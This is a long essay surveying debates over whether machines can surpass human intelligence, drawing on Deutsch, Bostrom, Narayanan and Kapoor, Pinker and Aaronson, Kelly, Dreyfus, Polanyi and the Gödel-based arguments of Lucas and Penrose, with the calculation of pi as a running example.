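A universal computer can carry out any calculation that any other computer can, given the right program and enough time and memory. It needs only a few basic operations, such as reading a symbol, writing a symbol, and choosing the next instruction based on what it has read. The science-fiction writer Greg Egan holds a similar view of minds. In *Interview with Greg Egan* (2009), he said he could program his 1988 Amiga to do anything his 2008 iMac did, except respond to outside events in real time, if he had the patience to swap floppy disks all day.

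A person with a pencil can carry out the basic operations too. Shanks died a century before the Chudnovsky brothers found their series, but a program that uses it works by adding, multiplying and copying digits, so he could have done any single step of StorageReview's 110-day calculation. At his actual pace of two digits every three days, however, 314 trillion digits would have taken about 1.3 trillion years, or more than ninety times the age of the universe. The true figure would be even higher, because later digits take more work than early ones.

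In "Creative Blocks", Deutsch argues from universality, the principle that a program on a general-purpose computer can imitate any physical object as closely as anyone likes, given enough time and memory. In the full essay, which *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet* quotes, he says that this principle was only a guess until he proved it in the 1980s. The brain is a physical object, so some program must be able to do what it does. Deutsch therefore accepts the process premise more firmly than most people do.

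Deutsch also takes universality to set an upper limit. In a conversation with the psychologist Steven Pinker, Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, he said that a program could be at most an artificial general intelligence, because no program can exceed the abilities of a universal computer. But a limit on what computers can compute doesn't show that the human mind is the best program they could run. The program in a washing machine stays within the same limit, and so does every chess program, good or bad.

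### From computing to understanding

Chimpanzees show the gap in the argument. In the podcast *Surviving the Cosmos* (2016), Deutsch told the writer Sam Harris that a chimpanzee's brain isn't much smaller than ours and could probably hold the knowledge of how to learn a language, though installing it would take surgery on individual neurons. By his account, chimpanzees have more or less adequate hardware, yet none understands quantum theory, so what a mind can understand must also depend on its program.

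Deutsch claims that the human program can create explanations. People guess why something happens, criticise their guesses, and keep the ones that survive, an account he takes from the philosopher Karl Popper. He thinks a mind with this ability, which he calls a universal explainer, can in principle arrive at any explanation there is. A machine with general intelligence would be another universal explainer, and so the same kind of thing as a person. But in extracts from the book in the forum discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, he calls it a guess that every true AI would be a person, and allows that there might be other levels of universality in between. He also thinks that nobody will build a machine with general intelligence without an advance in philosophy.

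Deutsch rejected the astrophysicist Martin Rees's suggestion that some aspects of reality may be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. He asked what our brains would lack. If they lack speed or memory, we can use computers, just as people have used pencil and paper for centuries. Einstein is supposed to have said that he and his pencil were cleverer than he was. If our brains lack something else, Deutsch considers Rees's suggestion equivalent to saying that the world can't be explained, which he thinks is no better than believing in the supernatural.

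But an idea that people can't grasp need not be supernatural. Chimpanzees can't grasp quantum theory, for example, and it isn't supernatural. Somebody else might be able to explain what we can't, unless people are already universal explainers, which is what Deutsch set out to show. That claim is hard to test because, as one commenter in the forum discussion pointed out, people can't think of an idea that they can't think of.

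Deutsch gave a better answer in Patel's *David Deutsch*, a 2022 podcast interview. Suppose some aliens have a special piece of brain for concepts that we lack. That piece can only be a computer that exchanges electrical and chemical signals with the rest of the brain. An artificial device could compute the same signals, so a person fitted with it could have the same concepts.

If Deutsch is right about physics, this is hard to dispute. But it doesn't show that machines could surpass people only in speed and memory, because the device might supply a quality that the person lacked. Deutsch accepts that the right surgery could also make a chimpanzee understand quantum theory, yet nobody would conclude that chimpanzees differ from people only in speed and memory.

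### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three ways in which a mind could far surpass ours:

- Speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster.
- Collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing system. It suits tasks that people can split into parts.
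- Quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and, in the words of the EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence*, "qualitatively much more intelligent".

Deutsch accepts that machines could surpass people in speed and numbers, but not in quality, which is the hardest of the three to define. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to the chapter, Bostrom explains quality by analogy with the difference between people and other animals, or between people who have a certain mental ability and people who lack it. The guide adds that one baker can be better than another by working faster, baking more cakes, or baking better ones. It's clear what ten times the speed would mean, but according to the guide it isn't obvious how to multiply quality.

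The history of pi gives a more definite idea of what quality might be. No increase in speed would let somebody who knew only the slow sum 1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − … calculate as many digits as Shanks did with Machin's formula. A mind of higher quality might regularly find such formulas that people miss. Deutsch could reply that a person did find this one, and that any good student can now learn it in an afternoon. That is true, but it's true of every formula people know, and nobody can test the claim on any others.

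The two views may also differ more in wording than in substance. The guide describes quality superintelligence as doing things that people can't do "in practice", while Deutsch's claim is about what people can do in principle. Bostrom thinks each of the three forms could eventually produce the others, so all three could indirectly do the same things. Deutsch similarly says that people can build whatever tools they need to catch up.

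### Lifetimes of work

Some calculations that people can do in principle would take longer than the stars will last. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025), a blog critique of Deutsch, compares his view to saying that all universal computers are equally capable, even though real ones have finite memory and run at very different speeds. One of the forum commenters made the same objection, arguing that a mind with too little memory can't entertain some theories, so a difference in quantity becomes a difference in kind.

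Deutsch conceded to Patel that people couldn't solve, within the age of the universe, some travelling-salesman problems, which ask for the shortest route through a set of cities. But he insists on separating limits of time and memory from limits on what a computer can do at all, because otherwise universality makes no sense. He's right about the theory of computation, which concerns what problems a machine could solve in principle. Whether machines will surpass people, however, is a question of performance, which depends heavily on time and memory.

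### Ideas that don't fit in the head

With paper, Shanks could carry out every step of a program without understanding its purpose. In the *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* discussion, a commenter imagined teaching his kindergarten self group theory, a branch of abstract algebra, and explaining what it implies for semiconductors. The child already knew enough arithmetic to learn each operation, but he would have had no idea why he was doing any of them, and he couldn't have worked out again any that he forgot.

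An adult might be in the same position with some ideas, because people can hold only a few causes and steps in mind at once. If an idea had forty parts that made sense only together, a person could write them all down and still be unable to think about them all at once. People partly overcome this limit by compressing ideas. A mathematician can treat a whole theorem as a single item and build on it, and anyone who learns quantum theory does the same. We don't know whether every true idea can be compressed like this, and the universality of computation doesn't settle the question.

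Deutsch replied to Harris that human thinking isn't short of memory, and that if an alien's knowledge did take up more room than a brain has, people could enlarge their brains. This deals with storage, but it deals with working memory only if the implants become part of the thinking, rather than just holding notes that can be looked up faster. The kindergarten commenter granted that if hardware were added slowly enough, his future self might come to understand anything, though that future self still couldn't explain it to him as he is now.

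### The step from ape to human

Many people find quality superintelligence plausible because evolution seems to have produced a jump in quality once already. Deutsch agrees that it did, but he doesn't think another jump will follow. He says in "Creative Blocks" that human thought differs in kind from ape thought, and that the information responsible must lie in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA.

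Harris found it suspicious that humanity should have "just barely crossed the finish line into infinity". The comparison with computers helps Deutsch answer him. A machine needs very little to become universal, and after that, extra features make it faster or more convenient without expanding the range of problems it can solve. If explanation works the same way, it's not surprising that the first species to cross the threshold only just crossed it. But Turing defined computation exactly enough for later mathematicians to prove things about it. Deutsch offers no comparably exact definition of explanation, so his belief that it has a similar threshold remains a conjecture.

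Differences among people raise a similar problem. Patel pointed out that more than a fifth of American adults scored at the lowest level in a literacy survey, where people struggle to add up a bank deposit slip. He asked whether these adults could have invented quantum computing. Deutsch said they could have, if they had first acquired the right knowledge and culture. He compared them to an acquaintance who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want to enough to learn it. Patel replied that identical twins raised in different families have very similar IQ scores, with a correlation of 0.8. Deutsch suggested that some trait nobody has measured might lead both families to treat the twins alike, but he had no evidence for it.

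Deutsch's main argument doesn't need this, since people could differ in speed and working memory from birth and still all be universal explainers. But he also believes that early humans could already create new explanations, and that they made almost no progress for hundreds of thousands of years because their cultures suppressed new ideas. If so, universality is less impressive than it sounds, because a mind can be universal in principle and still achieve almost nothing.

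### What the dispute changes in practice

A mind that ran a million times faster than a human one would surpass people even if its thinking were no better than theirs. *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) reproduces Bostrom's calculation that such a mind could do a thousand years of intellectual work in a working day. Thinking faster doesn't make experiments run faster, which could limit what the machine achieved in that time. But if its work were roughly as valuable as a thousand years of human thought, it would be a superintelligence by any practical standard. Deutsch's view is therefore compatible with the extrapolation's conclusion.

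The disagreement between Deutsch and Bostrom matters more for whether people could understand what such machines discover. A computer search found the formula for distant digits of pi, and mathematicians had no trouble following it. If Deutsch is right, people could in principle understand every machine discovery, although learning some of them might take more years than anyone has. Bostrom's view implies that people may have to accept some results without ever seeing why they are true, and rely on whatever independent checks they can find.

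The other practical question is whether people could keep up. Harris worried about machines that think a million times faster than us and so do 20,000 years of thinking in a week. Deutsch replied that after their first year of thinking, the machines would still be close enough to us to exchange ideas. But that year would last only about 32 seconds. Deutsch also argued that slower versions of the technology would come first, and that people could use them to speed up their own brains. Harris asked what would happen if building the machine was easier than connecting it to a brain. Deutsch thought this implausible, but when Harris pressed him, he agreed that no deep principle of computation rules out a disaster.

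## The view that most thinking is not limited by computation

Deutsch thinks machines can surpass people only in speed and memory. Other critics of the extrapolation go further and argue that even much more speed and memory would achieve little in most kinds of work. They accept that machines beat people at arithmetic and chess, but consider these tasks exceptions because people were limited by their speed. They mainly dispute the payoff premise, that a machine's advantages make it far better than people at most intellectual tasks.

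The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made an influential case for this view in "AI as Normal Technology", an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity and the internet did. Much of the essay is about how slowly people and organisations adopt new technology. That part is compatible with the extrapolation, since machines could surpass people at everything and still take decades to spread. But Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that in many fields machines won't surpass people by much.

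### Why chess is unusual

The main human weakness that Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge is speed, which they think explains why machines are so far ahead at chess. A person paired with a chess program can hardly do better than play whatever the program recommends. But most work needs neither long, fast calculations nor very fast reactions. When speed does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build a narrow automatic tool for the fast part and people stay in charge of the whole system.

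Chess is also unusual because both players see the whole board and the rules are simple and leave nothing to chance, according to Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*. Better algorithms and more computing power can therefore always make a program stronger. Translating a document or running an organisation depends at least as much on knowledge as on algorithms and computing power.

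But even in chess, the standard example of a task that rewards speed, machines needed good judgement as well as calculation to far surpass people. The blog Second Thoughts points out that the rigid calculation of IBM's Deep Blue wasn't enough to leave people far behind, and that modern versions of the program Stockfish also use neural networks. These networks estimate how promising a position is, which chess masters judge from experience.

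### Three kinds of limit

Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference, divides the limits on human ability into three kinds. The slides give an example of each but no definitions. A natural reading is:

- Computational limits, as in chess. People would play better if they could examine more positions.
- Intrinsic limits, as in writing. Readers want different things from an essay, so there is no best possible essay for a faster writer to find.
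- Knowledge limits, as in medical research. Nobody knows yet whether a new drug works, and someone has to test it to find out.

Extra speed directly removes only the first kind, and Narayanan's thesis is that "most tasks aren't like chess".

Most tasks have several limits at once, though. Medical researchers have to wait for trials, but they also have to choose which drugs to try, and better choices could save years of failed trials. Some missing knowledge can also be found without experiments. People who calculated pi before 1706 lacked Machin's formula, which he found by thinking. A better thinker might therefore still do better at a task that is "limited by knowledge".

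### People who use AI

Narayanan and Kapoor also think it is a mistake to compare machines with unaided people. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who have AI to help them. In their view, AI's effects depend on power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, and AI is another tool that gives people more of it. Modern people differ little in biology from their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools.

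By this standard, machines have never surpassed people at calculating pi, because anyone with the right program and server can equal the record, even though the machine does all the calculating. A person can match a machine at any task by accepting all its answers. It's more informative to compare the person and machine together with the machine alone. In chess, by Narayanan and Kapoor's own account, the person adds almost nothing.

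### Irreducible error and two predictions

In some fields there may be little left to gain, whoever does the work. Irreducible error is the error that remains in a prediction however good the predictor, because the outcome is partly chance. On the scale of the forecasting contest that Sotala cites, where lower scores are better, someone who gives a probability p to an event whose true probability is q can expect a score of

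2(p − q)² + 2q(1 − q)

The first term is the forecaster's error, and it vanishes when p equals q. The second remains even for a perfect forecaster. If a candidate has a 70% chance of winning, the second term is 0.42. A forecaster who says 60% can expect 0.44, so a perfect forecaster would do only slightly better.

The superforecasters' score of 0.25 would be about the best possible if every question had one answer with an 85% chance of being right. If the events were more predictable than that, a better score was possible, but we can't tell from the score alone whether they were.

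Narayanan and Kapoor think people are already close to the limit in many fields, and make predictions about two of them:

- AI will not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events, such as elections.
- AI will not be able to do so at persuading people to act against their own self-interest either.

They make the first prediction particularly for teams of forecasters, especially teams with simple automated tools. One could test it by giving an AI system and such a team the same questions on the same day, then comparing their scores after the events.

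A test of persuasion needs trained human persuaders for comparison, and the people they try to persuade must have something real to lose. Narayanan and Kapoor criticise an earlier evaluation of language models for not meeting this standard. Some of its tests only asked people whether they believed a claim. Others measured whether persuasion led them to donate a £20 bonus to charity, but people often give to charity anyway.

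Narayanan and Kapoor admit that both predictions are still somewhat vague, because they aren't sure how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses. Forecasters, for example, are often badly calibrated, so events they call 70% likely happen more or less often than that. Human persuaders run out of patience. But tirelessness is one of the advantages people claim for machines. If a chatbot won someone over by calmly answering objections for six hours, it would be odd to discount that because a person would have given up.

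### Is the limit at the human level?

The AI Futures Project, whose forecast *AI 2027* describes a rapid rise to superintelligence, replied to the essay in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which Scott Alexander co-wrote. The project accepts that some forecasting error is irreducible, but sees no reason to think that people have already reached the limit. People vary enormously in ability, and the best forecaster in a village of 100 will probably lose to the best in a city of a million. Someone looking for the upper limit might have chosen professional pundits in 1980, individual superforecasters in 2010, and teams of superforecasters without special tools in 2020, and would have guessed too low each time.

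The reply does concede that forecasting is a well-chosen example, since it is more plausibly near a limit than, say, generating energy.

Narayanan and Kapoor answered in September 2025 in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They complained that Alexander had treated human ability as a matter of biology, when they had argued that training and tools improve it. They also said that irreducible error isn't fixed, because better polling makes better forecasts possible. They claim that forecasting, unlike chess, has a fairly simple computational structure, so once a trained team has the available data and some simple tools, further calculation adds almost nothing.

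The history of forecasting partly supports this view. The improvements that the AI Futures Project lists came mostly from finding talented people and combining their judgements well, with only modest amounts of computing. But the history also shows that people repeatedly had more room to improve than anyone could see at the time. The view also assumes that a team can make full use of the data, but a language model could read far more local newspapers before an election than any team could.

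The team also can't use the AI system it is competing against. Advances in AI may improve both sides of the comparison, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, but if the team can copy the AI's forecasts, the prediction can't turn out to be wrong.

### Einstein at a thousand times the speed

Pinker, the psychologist who debated Deutsch, had a similar argument in 2022 with Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist known for his work on quantum computing. Pinker defined intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. By that definition, there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and he considered "general intelligence" a meaningless idea.

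In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, Aaronson (2022) replied with the example of an AI system that said whatever Einstein would have said, but thought a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. Aaronson thought almost anyone would call that superintelligent, whether or not they could define the word.

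Pinker objected that Einstein was no genius in many areas, and that Einstein's solution to the threat of nuclear war was a world government. He also argued that the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity, so speed hardly helps in searching them. There are 2ⁿ candidate theories that take n bits to write down. Since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, a searcher who is a thousand times faster can cover theories only about ten bits longer in the same time. He added that clinical trials and particle accelerators take time to produce data, so making scientists a thousand times faster would not speed up science by the same factor.

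Aaronson answered that the simulated Einstein would already have the real one's talent for finding the right theories among all the wrong ones, and would have the extra speed as well. The speed would be of little use only if Einstein would have discovered hardly more than he did even with a thousand years at his peak and all of modern knowledge, which Aaronson called a "radical, non-obvious position". The computer scientist Ernest Davis was less sure, commenting that a mediocre physicist of 1910, at a thousand times the speed, would have written thousands of mediocre papers, so speed may have little to do with genius.

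Pinker's point about experiments is harder to answer, but it applies more strongly to some discoveries than to others. Another commenter, Mateus Araújo, argued that the physics underlying special relativity was in place by 1862. If so, a fast enough thinker could have found the theory 43 years before Einstein did, without any new experiments.

### Superintelligent since the 1970s

The debate continued the next month. Pinker accepts that people who do well on one kind of intelligence test tend to do well on others, and that a general factor summarises this. The writer Sarah Constantin asked him why that factor couldn't extend well beyond the human range.

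Aaronson's *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* includes Pinker's answer. Pinker wrote that the general factor describes differences among people, much as an overall pentathlon score describes differences among athletes, but doesn't explain how minds work. He argued that if very high IQ scores were enough for superintelligence, it would have "been here since the 1970s". A few lines of code could already recall strings of digits far better than anyone, and old-fashioned programs could beat people at vocabulary and shape puzzles, but these abilities don't help a machine drive a car or cure cancer. Pinker compared superintelligence to Superman's powers. We have machines that fly and machines that see X-rays, but they use different technologies and don't share a single "superpower".

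This is a good objection to inferring general intelligence from skill at calculating pi. But Aaronson was describing a mind whose understanding and insight exceeded von Neumann's by as much as von Neumann's exceeded the average person's, and he explicitly excluded memory and calculating speed. He also pointed out that a nineteenth-century sceptic could have ridiculed the idea of one device that plays music, keeps a calendar, sends messages and does difficult calculations, all of which computers now do.

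Language models have since weakened Pinker's case that each task needs its own technology. In 2022 he wrote that nobody was using GPT-3, then the leading language model, to answer email or write legal briefs, except as a demonstration. The AI Futures Project cites a 2024 study in which 79% of legal professionals used AI, up from 19% a year earlier. Programmers and doctors use the same general-purpose systems. Pinker was more accurate about driving, where he thought machines were years if not decades from surpassing people. Four years later, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes self-driving cars as safer than human drivers.

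### Squirrels and colliders

Kevin Kelly (2017), the founding executive editor of *Wired*, thinks "smarter than humans" has no meaning, because intelligence has no single scale. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel and an octopus from least to most intelligent. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, and a calculator is better than people at arithmetic. Kelly expects people to build hundreds of new kinds of mind, each better than ours in some ways and worse in others.

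The AI Futures Project replies with a 2017 parody by Garfinkel and colleagues, which uses the same reasoning to argue that no machine can be larger than a person. Height, weight and volume can give different answers about whether a snake forty feet long and six inches wide is larger than a person, but a jumbo jet is clearly larger. Likewise, Mozart was certainly more intelligent than a tree shrew, even if it may be pointless to ask whether he was more intelligent than Einstein.

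A machine that was better than every person at every task would be superintelligent however the tasks were weighted, so superintelligence doesn't require a single scale of intelligence. Kelly replies that engineering always involves trade-offs, so a mind that does everything will do nothing as well as a specialist. That may be true of one design of fixed size, but a data centre can hold many specialised programs and switch between them. Kelly himself accepts that machines taken together already beat people at physical tasks.

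Kelly also argues against what he calls "thinkism", the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Cells age at their own pace, and an experiment on them can take years. Simulations can run faster than the real thing only by leaving something out, and someone still has to check them against reality. Narayanan and Kapoor add that experiments on people cause social harm, and that societies probably won't, and shouldn't, let AI developers quickly run many more of them.

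Kelly first criticised thinkism in 2008, and the blog post *Think Twice* (2013) replies that better minds need less data. In one study, half the participants recognised Napoleon in a portrait of only 6 by 7 pixels, which takes about 168 bits to store. This is less impressive than it looks, because the participants had spent their lives looking at faces and had seen pictures of Napoleon before. But a machine could also bring a lot of earlier learning to a new experiment.

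History provides better evidence. According to *Think Twice*, the ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had everything they needed to make hot-air balloons except the idea, and the first historic flight did not take place until 1783. The post also suggests that researchers can get more out of experiments by running many at once, speeding some up, and choosing more useful ones. A better mind might then learn from ten experiments what others learn from a thousand.

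That last figure is a guess, and no choice of experiments could have revealed a collider's results before it was built. Kelly is right that thinking alone isn't enough, but that doesn't mean the limit is at the level of human thinking. He concedes that he could be wrong and that the chance of a superhuman AI is "greater than zero".

The AI Futures Project argues that self-driving cars took over two decades to develop partly because machines needed far more experience than people do to learn to drive. Teenagers learn in a few months of irregular practice. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the long development time to the need for safe testing in the real world, but better learning methods could reduce the amount of experience machines need.

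### The position in November 2026

By the time Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan restated the position in November 2026, they expected AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly. They announced a research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab, and set out four theses:

- Advanced AI is a transformative technology that could bring broad benefits.
- The pace of change in society will depend more on people and organisations than on AI's capabilities.
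- Existing institutions provide stability, but need serious reform.
- Society needs many defences against AI's risks, and the most neglected is resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm.

Kapoor and colleagues take a position between people who expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle and people who want to preserve institutions as they are. In medicine, for example, one side predicts that AI will soon cure nearly all diseases, and the other replies that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree about the trials, but in effect they treat Kelly's objection as a problem to work on. They ask whether testing could be faster, for instance by doing more of it in computer simulations.

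None of the four theses concerns how close people are to the limits of performance, the part of the 2025 essay that most directly contradicted the extrapolation. Kapoor and colleagues instead see a "growing chasm" between AI's results on tasks whose answers are easy to verify and its results on open-ended ones. Calculating pi is still among the tasks that suit machines, but for a different reason. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor explained machines' success at chess by speed, whereas the new division depends on how easy the answer is to check.

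The evidence for the chasm includes an experiment in which AI agents tried to do open-ended AI research. Expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" the agents' papers. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test regularly with better models.

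## The view that human thought cannot be reduced to a procedure

While Narayanan, Pinker and Kelly doubt that machines would gain much by thinking faster, other critics doubt that a machine could do the thinking at all. They argue that there is an algorithm for calculating pi but none for human understanding, or none that a machine could run or acquire in a realistic time. Most of them therefore reject the process premise. Some appeal to skills that people can't put into words, some to a theorem of mathematical logic, and some to the difficulty of learning or modelling human behaviour.

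### Four predictions for 1967

In a 1957 lecture, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, divided problems into well-structured and ill-structured ones. People can state a well-structured problem, such as calculating pi, exactly and in numbers, and solve it by a known and practical method. Most problems are ill-structured. An executive drafting a sick-leave policy is looking for words rather than numbers, and nobody has an exact measure of a good school system. Simon and Newell conceded in the lecture, which Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes at length, that most of the important decisions in organisations are ill-structured.

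But they thought computers would soon handle these problems too, because researchers were learning to program them with heuristics, the rules of thumb that people use when they have no exact method. They predicted that within ten years:

- a computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing;
- a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem;
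- a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value;
- most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about such programs.

In October 1960 a ten-year-old novice beat their chess program in 35 moves. The chess prediction came true in 1997, after forty years instead of ten, when IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov. People still disagreed in 2001 about whether computers had produced the theorem or the music, according to *Can mathematics be done by machine?*, a set of Columbia University course slides. Nobody can reasonably dispute the theorem now that AI systems have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The prediction about psychology did worst. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) describes how AI and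 psychology worked closely together for decades but had largely lost touch by about 2000.

Simon never recanted his four predictions. When the philosopher William Rapaport emailed to ask where the one about chess had appeared, Simon replied that all four were "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and that he would make them again in the same position (Rapaport and Simon, 1998).

### Dreyfus and the man in the tree

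Before the ten years had passed, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) described the same pattern in game playing, problem solving and translation: a striking early success, then unexpected difficulties. His paper, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, was written for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. In translation, researchers built mechanical dictionaries quickly, but five US government agencies then spent about $16 million without getting good translations. In geometry, a leading scientist claimed that a program had found a proof about isosceles triangles that the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years, but Dreyfus found that historians credited the same proof to Pappus, who lived around AD 300.

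Two AI researchers had defined progress as movement towards the ultimate goal. Dreyfus replied that, by that definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards reaching the moon. Researchers had solved the easiest problems and assumed that the rest were of the same kind, a mistake the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel called the "first step fallacy".

Dreyfus also tried to explain why the programs had stalled. In one recorded game, a chess player began by noticing that the opponent's rook was undefended. Players consider fewer than a hundred positions before a move, so this player could hardly have found the rook by checking every piece in turn. Dreyfus thought the look of the whole board had drawn the player's attention to it.

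Everyday problems are harder, because nobody can list in advance what might matter. Someone betting on a horse usually considers its age, jockey and past performance. But the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may have just had a fight with the owner. A program could never finish checking every such possibility, but if it ignored them all, it would sometimes miss the fact that decided the race.

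Language raised a further difficulty because the meaning of each word in a sentence depends partly on the others. A program that needs the exact meanings of the other words before it can determine the meaning of one will never determine any. People instead leave meanings vague and make them only as precise as they need.

Dreyfus sorted tasks into four kinds according to how much they depend on these human abilities:

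| Kind of task | Examples | Could a digital computer do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Word-by-word translation; simple mazes | Yes |
| Simple formal | Noughts and crosses; draughts; reading a typed page | Yes |
| Complex formal | Chess; go; proving theorems where no mechanical method exists | Only to a small extent |
| Non-formal | Riddles; translating in context; recognising varied and distorted patterns | No |

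He thought major progress on the last two kinds would require an entirely different sort of computer, of which the brain was the only known example.

### Knowing without being able to tell

The philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, gave a more general account of such abilities. People can ride a bicycle without being able to explain how they keep their balance, and some have entirely wrong ideas about it. Thinking about the separate movements can even disrupt the skill, as when a batsman misses the stroke because he looks at the bat instead of the ball.

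Recognition works in the same way. Most descriptions of a face fit millions of people, yet we can pick out a friend at a glance. The British police used 550 slides of eyes, lips, chins and other features to build likenesses of suspects, and even then a likeness was only one clue among others. In one set of experiments, psychologists showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The participants came to expect a shock after the right syllables, but named the wrong ones when asked to identify them.

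In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014), the economist David Autor coined the term "Polanyi's paradox" for the fact that people often know more about how the world works than they can state. Programmers have to state what a traditional program should do, so the paradox seems to put much human work beyond computers. One of Polanyi's examples was driving, a skill he thought no amount of theory about cars could replace.

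Self-driving cars are now safer than human drivers, according to Kapoor and colleagues. AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the world champion at go and later lost to a version that had taught itself the game. Language models translate whole documents in context and answer riddles. All of these run on digital computers, so Dreyfus was wrong about what such machines could do. According to *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, by the AI researcher Seymour Papert (1968), Dreyfus also argued in 1967 that a computer-controlled arm could hardly be fast enough for ping-pong. Engineers have since built robots that play it.

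Dreyfus was right about something important, though, since nobody ever wrote down the rules for recognising a face or translating a novel. Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart later contrasted two schools of AI research, that of Simon and Newell, which used logic and explicit symbols, and one that used statistics and took the brain as its model. The second school produced today's learned systems.

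Training a neural network resembles Polanyi's account of how a pupil learns a skill. Teachers give instructions and point to examples, but pupils have to discover for themselves what the teacher can't tell them. Similarly, developers show a network examples, and training adjusts its internal numbers until the outputs fit. The finished network only does arithmetic with those numbers, so it is a procedure in the same sense as a program for calculating pi, even though nobody can read off from it a rule for recognising a face. People's inability to state their tacit knowledge therefore doesn't show that they follow no procedure.

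In *LAIbor Economics* (2026), a set of lecture slides, Autor now uses Polanyi's distinction to explain how AI differs from traditional computing. But the paradox is still used as an argument against machines. MIT SHASS's *Why AI can't replicate the experienced executive's gut instinct* (2026) reports that a *Forbes* article cited it to support the claim that AI can't mimic intuition.

An executive's intuition may be harder for a machine to learn than a driver's, because training needs examples. Executives make few large decisions, nobody records most of what goes into them, and the results take years to appear. But people need examples too, and Sotala's survey of professions suggests that experts don't develop reliable intuition without quick, clear feedback.

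The first-step fallacy is still a fair warning, because success at well-structured problems doesn't guarantee success at ill-structured ones. Simon and Newell's old boundary between the two is close to the "growing chasm" that Kapoor and colleagues see between checkable and open-ended tasks. But since 1965, machines have passed several of the points where Dreyfus thought digital computers would have to stop, so they have progressed further than his analogy of climbing a tree to reach the moon suggested.

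### Gödel's theorem

A separate argument starts from mathematics, the field in which exact rules have worked best. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent set of exact rules can prove every truth of arithmetic. (A set of rules is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite.)

For any suitable system of rules S, Gödel showed how to construct a statement G about whole numbers that amounts to "S cannot prove G". If S proved G, it could also prove that a proof of G exists, because S can check its own proofs. That would contradict G. So if S is consistent, it can't prove G, which means G is true.

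Maguire, Moser and Maguire (2020), in *Are people smarter than machines?*, outline how the philosopher J. R. Lucas used this in 1961 to argue that people are not machines. Penrose, who had doubted that anyone would ever find ten sevens in a row in pi, developed the argument further in 1994. In its simplest form it goes as follows:

1. Suppose that some machine can prove exactly the same statements of arithmetic as a human mathematician. Since it is a machine, its proofs follow some system of rules S.
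2. If S is consistent, the machine can't prove G.
3. The mathematician can see that G is true.
4. The mathematician can therefore do something that the machine can't, which contradicts the first step.

The same reasoning applies to any machine, so Lucas concluded that none can match the human mind.

Critics mostly attack the third step. Gödel's reasoning shows only that if S is consistent, G is true. The machine can prove that much too, as the philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed out in 1960. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician has to know that S is consistent. That may be easy when S is a short list of axioms from a textbook. But here S has to capture everything a mathematician could ever prove, so it might be as complicated as a brain, and nobody could tell by inspecting it whether it was free of contradictions.

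Mathematicians also can't assume that their own reasoning is consistent. Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, spent years deriving arithmetic from principles that seemed obvious, until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them. Gödel also proved that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. So if people are consistent machines, we should expect them to be unable to prove that they are consistent. Penrose replies that individual mathematicians make mistakes but can correct them, and that his argument concerns what they can establish beyond doubt. But he still needs to know that this idealised reasoning never goes wrong, which a long record of corrected errors doesn't prove.

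Critics of Lucas also often cite the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." If he asserts it, he contradicts himself. Everybody else can see that it is true and say so without contradiction, but nobody concludes that they have a higher kind of mind than Lucas.

### Turing's reply

Turing answered an earlier version of this argument in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), which replaced the question of whether machines can think with the imitation game. In this game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing accepted that for every machine there are questions it will answer wrongly or not at all. One such question describes a second machine, related to the first in a certain way, and asks whether the second machine will ever answer "Yes" to any question.

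Turing replied, first, that people had only asserted, without proof, that the human intellect has no such limits. Second, he argued, people give wrong answers too often to feel very superior when a machine makes a mistake. Third, anyone who catches one machine in a mistake has beaten only that machine. There might be people cleverer than any given machine, he wrote, but "there might be other machines cleverer again, and so on".

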